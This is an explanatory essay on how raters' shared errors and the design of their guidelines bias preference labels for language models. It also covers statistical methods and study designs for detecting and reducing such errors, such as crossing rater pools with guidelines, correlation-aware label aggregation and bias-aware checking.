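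The same difficulty affects studies of whose opinions a model expresses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and others, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, for the finding that language models disproportionately reflect the views of certain demographic groups. If those groups are also common among raters, the raters could be the reason, but so could the people who write most of the text on the internet, or the developer's decisions about how the model should discuss politics.

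*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models directly, which gives evidence closer to the labels. It found that reward models consistently favoured the opinions of some social groups over others. On a set of survey questions, different reward models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. But the choice of reward model had the strongest influence on how closely the scores matched any group's opinions. The similar rankings could come from similar raters or from similar pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

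*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) strongly supports that rival explanation. In an experiment, researchers trained reward models from different base models (models fresh from pretraining) while controlling the source and amount of preference data. The reward models still differed in their values, and the researchers traced differences between the Llama and Gemma families back to the base models. Labels could still have added biases of their own. But if two reward models can learn from the same labels and end up with different values, a resemblance to one group of people isn't enough to show that the raters caused it.

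### The word "delve"

The best-known claim of this kind concerns the word "delve", which chatbots became notorious for overusing. Some commentators suggested that the overuse came from raters in African countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common in formal English. On this view, raters preferred replies that sounded like good writing to them, and training on those preferences led chatbots to use the word with everyone.

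This is arithmetically possible. In the table above, a preference of 53 to 47 was enough to raise a rare habit from 1 percent of replies to 10 percent when the penalty was weak. So the raters would need only a slight preference for the word, and might not notice they had it.

The conjecture holds only if raters from places where "delve" is popular labelled a substantial share of the data and chose replies containing the word more often than other raters would have. If people everywhere find such words impressive, the raters would still be the cause, but not because of their variety of English. The word might also have been common in the formal writing used for pretraining, or in the sample answers the model learned to imitate before anyone compared its replies.

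Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. A researcher could count how often the word appears in a model's replies before and after preference training, which would show when the habit grew. They could also ask people in several countries to choose between texts that differ only in that word. A shared regional habit should produce a clear preference in one country and a weaker one elsewhere.

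Models can also resemble groups other than the suspected raters. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content moderation judgments with those of ten demographic groups. When the researchers built the models' profiles from three other datasets, the models were consistently least like men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most like women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. We would expect the opposite if models had broadly absorbed the outlook of young African raters. However, this result doesn't refute the conjecture, because judging offensive text is different from choosing words.

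### Does this apply to the models of 2026?

Any model that learns from pairwise choices, old or new, can pick up a consistent mistake in those choices, and newer models may be better at detecting the subtle features that raters reward. The sizes of the effects are much harder to generalize to current models. Anthropic's preference model dates from 2022, PRISM's ratings date from late 2023 and cover replies limited to 50 words, and the largest model that Ali and colleagues trained had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

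Developers also now rely less on direct human labels and more on rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A rater's taste in prose doesn't directly affect such a reward. Shapira and colleagues note that if the reward is biased, the bias comes from how the test was specified.

Developers also use AI models to write labels, which removes some human habits but still allows others. If a developer gives an AI judge a rule that contradicts the policy, the judge may apply that rule to millions of replies, whereas human raters would occasionally disobey it. An AI judge that learned from human labels can also pass on the mistakes in those labels.

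Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preference data may matter less in future, but argue that it remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. OpenAI's large contractor projects also suggest that human judgment is still heavily used. For current models, then, the older findings are more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how often they occur.

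A shared labelling error can do harm in evaluation even if it never affects training. Suppose a model learns only from automatic tests and sometimes gives dangerous advice about insulin. If the raters who check its replies have all learned to flag only advice about painkillers, they will mark the insulin advice as safe, and the developer will have no reason to correct the model.

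## How can shared error be detected and reduced?

If every rater on a project has learned to overlook dangerous advice about insulin, adding another rater from that project won't expose the mistake. The developer has to compare the labels with something that doesn't share the cause of the error, such as labels from raters elsewhere, labels made under different instructions, or facts from an outside source.

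### Why the usual checks miss it

Most projects judge label quality by inter-rater agreement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications on label quality and interviews with ten people who had worked on labelling projects. Most of those who managed projects tried to reach high agreement. Several also said that high agreement doesn't mean the labels are correct, but they felt outsiders would not accept the labels without it.

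James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. Tight deadlines may also produce it by pushing raters toward the same superficial judgment.

Gold labels are the other common check. If the people who wrote the guidelines also write the gold labels, they will probably repeat their mistakes. A gold set can also miss whole types of item. If insulin comes up in 2 percent of replies, a random sample of 50 gold items has a 36 percent chance of containing none of them.

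Researchers rarely ask the same rater to label an item twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology included this check. The check is good for catching raters who click at random, but a rater who has learned a wrong rule will give the same wrong answer both times.

### Reliability and validity

Harvey and colleagues argue that labelling is a form of measurement, so researchers should assess both its reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is correct. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

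In one four-stage framework, the team defines a concept, turns the definition into guidelines and questions, has raters apply them, and examines the results. Agreement among raters mostly tests the third stage, so it can't reveal a flawed definition.

Social scientists have several ways to assess validity. The questions in the table follow Harvey and colleagues, and the examples are hypothetical.

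| Type of validity | Question | Example for safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look right? | A doctor reads 100 medical replies that raters marked safe |
| Content | Do the labels cover the whole concept? | An outsider compares the guidelines with the policy |
| Convergent | Do the labels match valid labels of related concepts? | The team compares them with a pharmacist's list of dangerous doses |
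| Discriminant | Do the labels reflect things they shouldn't? | A program tries to guess from the labels which vendor supplied them |

Nearly all the interviewees informally checked a sample of labels themselves but did not publish what they found. This is a weak check for shared error if the person checking also wrote the guidelines. More usefully, one interviewee asked people who knew the relevant theories to score each label's definition for clarity, practicality and fit with the theory.

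Harvey and colleagues also warn against applying the wrong remedy. They distinguish five sources of bad labels: raters who don't follow instructions, instructions that lack detail, items with too little information, judgments that depend on personal values, and raters from the wrong population. Retraining helps when raters don't follow instructions, but not when the instructions lack detail. They cite a 2025 study of managers who treated low agreement as a sign of careless work and refused to pay many raters, although the tasks may have been unclear.

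A clear but wrong rule doesn't fit any of the five categories, because the raters have followed their instructions and the instructions are detailed enough to settle the answer. A team that used the categories to diagnose bad labels would also need to check whether each rule matches the policy.

### Changing the raters, the guidelines or the reference

The most direct test for a mistake shared by one pool's raters is to have another pool relabel a sample. The second pool needs to be recruited and trained separately, and its raters shouldn't see the first pool's labels or discuss items with the first pool's raters.

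Suppose the first pool misreads a tenth of the items, as in the earlier worked example. Its raters are right 35 percent of the time on those items and 85 percent of the time on the rest. The second pool's raters are right 85 percent of the time on all items. The developer compares the majority labels from five-rater panels in each pool on 1,000 items.

| Panels compared | Items with different majority labels | Of these, items the first pool misreads |
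|---|---|---|
| Two from the first pool | 83 | 36 |
| One from each pool | 122 | 75 |

The first row shows how much disagreement to expect within one pool. Without it, the developer couldn't tell whether 122 disagreements were unusual. In the second row, more than half of the disagreements come from a tenth of the items, so someone who read all 122 would have a good chance of spotting what those items have in common.

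To test the guidelines, the developer can ask a second team to write new ones from the same policy, then randomly assign raters to one version or the other. The second team should not see the first version, since editing it would probably preserve its mistakes. If the assignment were not random, and one vendor used the old version while another used the new one, a difference in labels could come from the vendors rather than the guidelines.

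Some labels can be checked against outside facts. For example, Anthropic could have clicked the links in the replies its raters rewarded to see whether they worked. Such checks catch mistakes even when every rater pool and every set of guidelines shares them. But they work only where the label depends on something that can be looked up, so checking links can't establish that a reply is helpful.

### Crossing pools with guidelines

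A developer who suspects both the rater pool and the guidelines can test them together. The test uses two sets of guidelines, X and Y, written from the same policy by two teams working independently.

| | Guidelines X | Guidelines Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 5 raters label all 300 items | 5 other raters label all 300 items |
| Pool B | 5 raters label all 300 items | 5 other raters label all 300 items |

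The test takes 20 people and 6,000 labels. Each person sees only one version of the guidelines, because someone who had read both would still remember the first while labeling with the second.

The analysis splits each label into parts:

label = average + item + pool's reading of the item + guidelines' effect on the item + effect of that pool with those guidelines + individual remainder

Chew and colleagues use a model with terms for the item, the rater and the occasion. The model here adds terms for the two shared causes, which the developer can estimate by comparing pairs of raters. The correlations below are invented, and the method assumes that labels vary about equally in all four cells.

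| What two raters share | Parts their labels have in common | Correlation between their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pool and guidelines | Item, pool, guidelines, combination | 0.50 |
| Pool only | Item, pool | 0.35 |
| Guidelines only | Item, guidelines | 0.38 |
| Neither | Item | 0.25 |

Subtracting the last row from the second gives 0.10, the share of variance due to the pool. Subtracting it from the third gives 0.13, the share due to the guidelines. The combination of pool and guidelines accounts for the remaining 0.02.

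The developer can make these estimates without the correct answers, because every pair of raters sees the same items and the item part cancels in the subtraction. But the developer does need the correct answers to find out which pool or which guidelines are wrong. Any mistake that all 20 raters make is included in the item part and cancels too, so the developer should still check some items against an outside reference.

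A comparison of two pools gives little evidence about how much vendors differ in general. It also doesn't show whether a difference between the pools comes from recruitment, background or training.

Earlier studies filled in only part of this layout. Röttger and colleagues filled one row, with a single pool and three sets of instructions. Rastogi and colleagues filled only two opposite corners, because the policy raters and diverse crowd they compared on AI-generated images differed in both background and the question they answered.

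### The 720 relabelled Anthropic items

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) changed the format of the question. They took 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with two candidate replies. The raters were 33 computer science graduate students, with two students labeling each item.

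Each student did the task twice, at different times. In one format, the student saw both replies and chose the better one or neither. In the other, the student rated each reply separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out the preference from the scores.

| Comparison | Same answer | Opposite replies preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 19% |
| Two students, both rating | 54% | 14% |
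| Same student, choosing and rating | 60% | 12% |

Changing the format altered answers about as often as switching to a different student did, though it caused outright reversals somewhat less often. Agreement between students was similar in both formats, so a manager who checked only agreement would not have noticed that many labels had changed.

It isn't clear how much of the change came from the format. The students never answered the same question twice in the same format, so some may simply have changed their minds.

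The items students disagreed on most also differed between formats, with an overlap of only about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. But with only two students per item, chance would also make the overlap small.

The study does help check for one possible shared error, favouring whichever reply is read first. When choosing between two replies, students preferred the first 43 percent of the time and the second 37 percent. But the first replies also did better when students rated each reply separately, with 23 percent getting the top score compared with 16 percent of the second replies, so the first replies were probably better.

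The experiment can't show which mistakes the students shared without comparing their labels with those of a separate pool or with an outside standard. The students came from one course and attended the same type of one-hour training session, and there were no reference answers. The researchers also deliberately kept the instructions vague to encourage different interpretations.

### Modelling the correlation between raters

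Statistical models that combine labels can account for shared causes of error, for example by grouping raters by source. In the model that Vempaty and colleagues analyse, each hidden group has its own reliability, and each member's reliability varies around it. Members' answers are independent once the groups are known. A single setting controls how many groups are likely, from one for everybody to one for each person.

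This model captures only part of the problem. In it, members of an unreliable group are all likely to be wrong, but each picks a wrong answer at random. People who used the same faulty guide to dog breeds would probably choose the same wrong breed. The difference disappears when there are only two possible labels, because there is only one wrong answer to choose.

Grouping raters by overall error rate has a similar weakness. Two people may each miss a fifth of harmful replies but miss completely different ones, so their errors could be independent.

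In *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019) present EBCC, a model that in effect sorts the items under each true label into hidden types and lets each rater's reliability vary by type. In the model, raters' answers are correlated because some types mislead many raters at once.

In a hypothetical example, half of all replies are harmful, and each rater marks 90 percent of those as harmful. Of the harmless replies, 90 percent are ordinary, and each rater wrongly marks 10 percent of those as harmful. The other 10 percent explain what a slur means, and each rater wrongly marks 90 percent of those as harmful.

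Now suppose five raters all mark a reply as harmful. A method that assumes independence uses the average false alarm rate, which is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. It puts the odds that the reply is harmful at (0.9 / 0.18)⁵, or 3,125 to 1. A method that allows for the two types calculates the chance of five false alarms separately for each:

0.9 × 0.1⁵ + 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.059

The chance of five correct answers on a harmful reply is 0.9⁵, or 0.590, so the real odds are only about 10 to 1.

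On 17 real datasets, EBCC had the highest average accuracy among the methods that Li and colleagues compared. This is good evidence that modelling correlation can improve labels in practice. But Li and colleagues measured accuracy against reference answers, and if those answers contain the same mistake the raters made, a method scores higher for reproducing it.

Any such method is also limited in what it can learn from labels alone. In the example, raters mark explanations of slurs as harmful exactly as often as they mark truly harmful replies. No amount of voting data could separate the two types, so the developer would need correct answers for at least some of the items.

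### When another check adds nothing

*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to deciding whether a developer should accept a first label, ask someone to check it, collect a fresh label, or send the item to a more reliable judge. The method jointly tracks whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is active.

In a simplified version with one bias, the chance that a check supports the label is

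σ(w + b) if the label is right, and σ(−w + b) if it is wrong

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that reward models use. The number w describes how well a checker can tell right from wrong, and b is the push from the bias, which is zero when the bias is inactive. With w = 1 and an active bias of b = 2 in favour of the label, the chances are:

| | Bias inactive | Bias active |
|---|---|---|
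| Label right | 73% | 95% |
| Label wrong | 27% | 73% |

Checks support a right label without bias as often as a wrong label with bias. Repeated checks can eliminate the other two possibilities, but Yang and colleagues prove that no number of checks changes the odds between these two.

Suppose that, before any checks, the label has a 70 percent chance of being right and the bias has a 30 percent chance of being active. If the label is wrong and the bias is active, the estimated chance that the label is right will settle at 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84 percent. With a method that ignores the bias, the estimate would keep rising as checks accumulated. If 15 of 20 checks supported the label, that method would multiply the odds in the label's favour by about 22,000.

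A fresh label can help if the bias affects it differently. Suppose a new rater is as skilled as the first but only a quarter as affected by the bias, perhaps because the first label is hidden. The new rater will agree with a right label 73 percent of the time and with a wrong one 38 percent of the time, so one disagreement would lower the estimated chance that the first label is right from 84 to 70 percent. But if the bias affects an equally skilled new rater at full strength, the fresh label is as uninformative as another check.

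The exact tie requires particular numbers, but real data can come close to it. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, Yang and colleagues found that later judgments by AI models supported wrong first choices 68.5 percent of the time and right ones 68.8 percent of the time. More checks would have cost money and revealed almost nothing about which first choices were right.

JABER's fact-checking experiment shows how a different source can help correct a shared error. One false claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937. The AI judges had all read a background note that gave the date as September 22. A check and a fresh label both supported the claim, and JABER's estimated probability that it was true reached 76 percent. The method still sent the claim to another model, which hadn't seen the note. That model looked up the evidence itself and correctly rejected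 the claim.

JABER made no errors on the 40 test claims, and a version that ignored shared bias made one. Two simpler versions that allowed for bias also made none, so the experiment doesn't show that the full method is more accurate. In simulations, tracking correctness and bias together reduced the combined cost of checking and mistakes by an average of 4.65 percent compared with tracking them separately.

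Yang and colleagues didn't compare separate pools of human raters. Their method also requires a list of possible biases and an estimate of how strongly each affects each kind of check. A crossed test of pools and guidelines could supply some of those estimates, but a bias that nobody has listed would still go undetected.

### Spreading the work across several pools

When a test reveals a specific cause of shared error, the easiest remedy is usually to remove that cause, for example by correcting a rule or adding insulin to the worked examples. Harvey and colleagues also suggest letting raters report that an item can't be labelled. Raters who don't know where a user lives then wouldn't have to guess which suicide hotline is useful.

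Using raters from several pools gives some protection against causes of shared error that nobody has found yet. Suppose a tenth of the error variance is shared by everyone in a pool, so errors have a correlation of 0.1 within a pool and none between pools. As calculated earlier, 40 raters from one pool are then worth about 8 independent raters. Ten raters from one pool are worth 10 / 1.9, or about 5.3, so four separate pools of ten are worth about 21.

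This calculation leaves out the guidelines. If another tenth of the error variance comes from guidelines that all the pools use, then for n raters divided equally among k pools,

variance of the average = v × (0.1 + 0.1 / k + 0.8 / n)

where v is the variance of one rater's errors. The first term, which belongs to the guidelines, doesn't shrink as the developer adds pools or raters.

| 40 raters divided into | Effective number, no guideline error | Effective number, shared guideline error |
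|---|---|---|
| 1 pool | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| 4 pools | 21.1 | 6.9 |
| 8 pools | 28.6 | 7.5 |
| 40 pools | 40.0 | 8.2 |

Under shared guidelines, even an unlimited number of raters in separate pools would provide no more information than 10 independent raters. If the guidelines wrongly class explanations of slurs as harmful, four pools that follow them will all produce the same wrong label. The developer may trust that label more because four separate vendors agree on it.

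In this example, four pools with four separately written guidelines would be equivalent to about 14 independent raters. But if a whole dataset were labeled under four versions of a policy, raters would disagree wherever the versions did. It is better to label a sample under a second version to find the faulty rule, correct it, and then give everyone the corrected guidelines.

The pools also have to label the same items. If each of four vendors labels a different quarter of the items, one vendor's mistake affects only that quarter, but no other vendor's labels can outvote it. If a developer can afford four labels per item, getting one from each vendor is equivalent to having four independent raters, while getting all four from the same vendor is equivalent to having about three.

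Separate pools help most if they have different weaknesses. In simulations by Vempaty and colleagues, pairs of workers did better when one tended to be reliable where the other was not, and worse when their reliabilities rose and fell together. Two vendors that recruit graduates from the same universities may have raters with similar weaknesses.

### What it costs

Mixed pools tend to disagree more. James notes that a group of similar experts may agree closely but amplify the biases they share, while a more varied group gives noisier labels that can reveal other points of view. The calculation above assumes that every pool is equally accurate. If a new vendor's raters are much less careful, their extra random error can outweigh the benefit of their independence.

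Managers may also misread the extra disagreement as poor work by the new vendor. If they score the new pool against the old pool's answers and drop the vendor for scoring badly, the developer loses the second opinion it paid for.

Each pool of raters needs its own contract, training and supervision. Seven of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said limits such as cost and time kept them from regularly using experts, so many projects probably couldn't afford several full teams.

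Testing a sample is much cheaper. A project with 100,000 items and five labels per item needs 500,000 labels. Having five people from a second pool relabel 1,000 of the items adds 5,000 labels, or 1 percent, plus the cost of setting up the second pool. The crossed test with 300 items adds 6,000 labels, or 1.2 percent.

The law can also rule out hiring by demographic group, as it did for OpenAI's InstructGPT team. A company can still recruit in several countries or use vendors that draw on different professions, though this gives it less control over the mix of raters.

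The developer has to choose a target standard before paying for any of this, because the standard determines who can settle a disagreement between pools. The people responsible for a policy can say which pool misread it, and a doctor can say whether a dose is dangerous, but only a representative sample can show what the public thinks.

Statistics can inform this choice but can't settle it. Chew and colleagues offer a test of whether labels behave as if each item had one true answer or as if the truth varied from rater to rater. But people can disagree about whether a dose is dangerous even though that question has one true answer.
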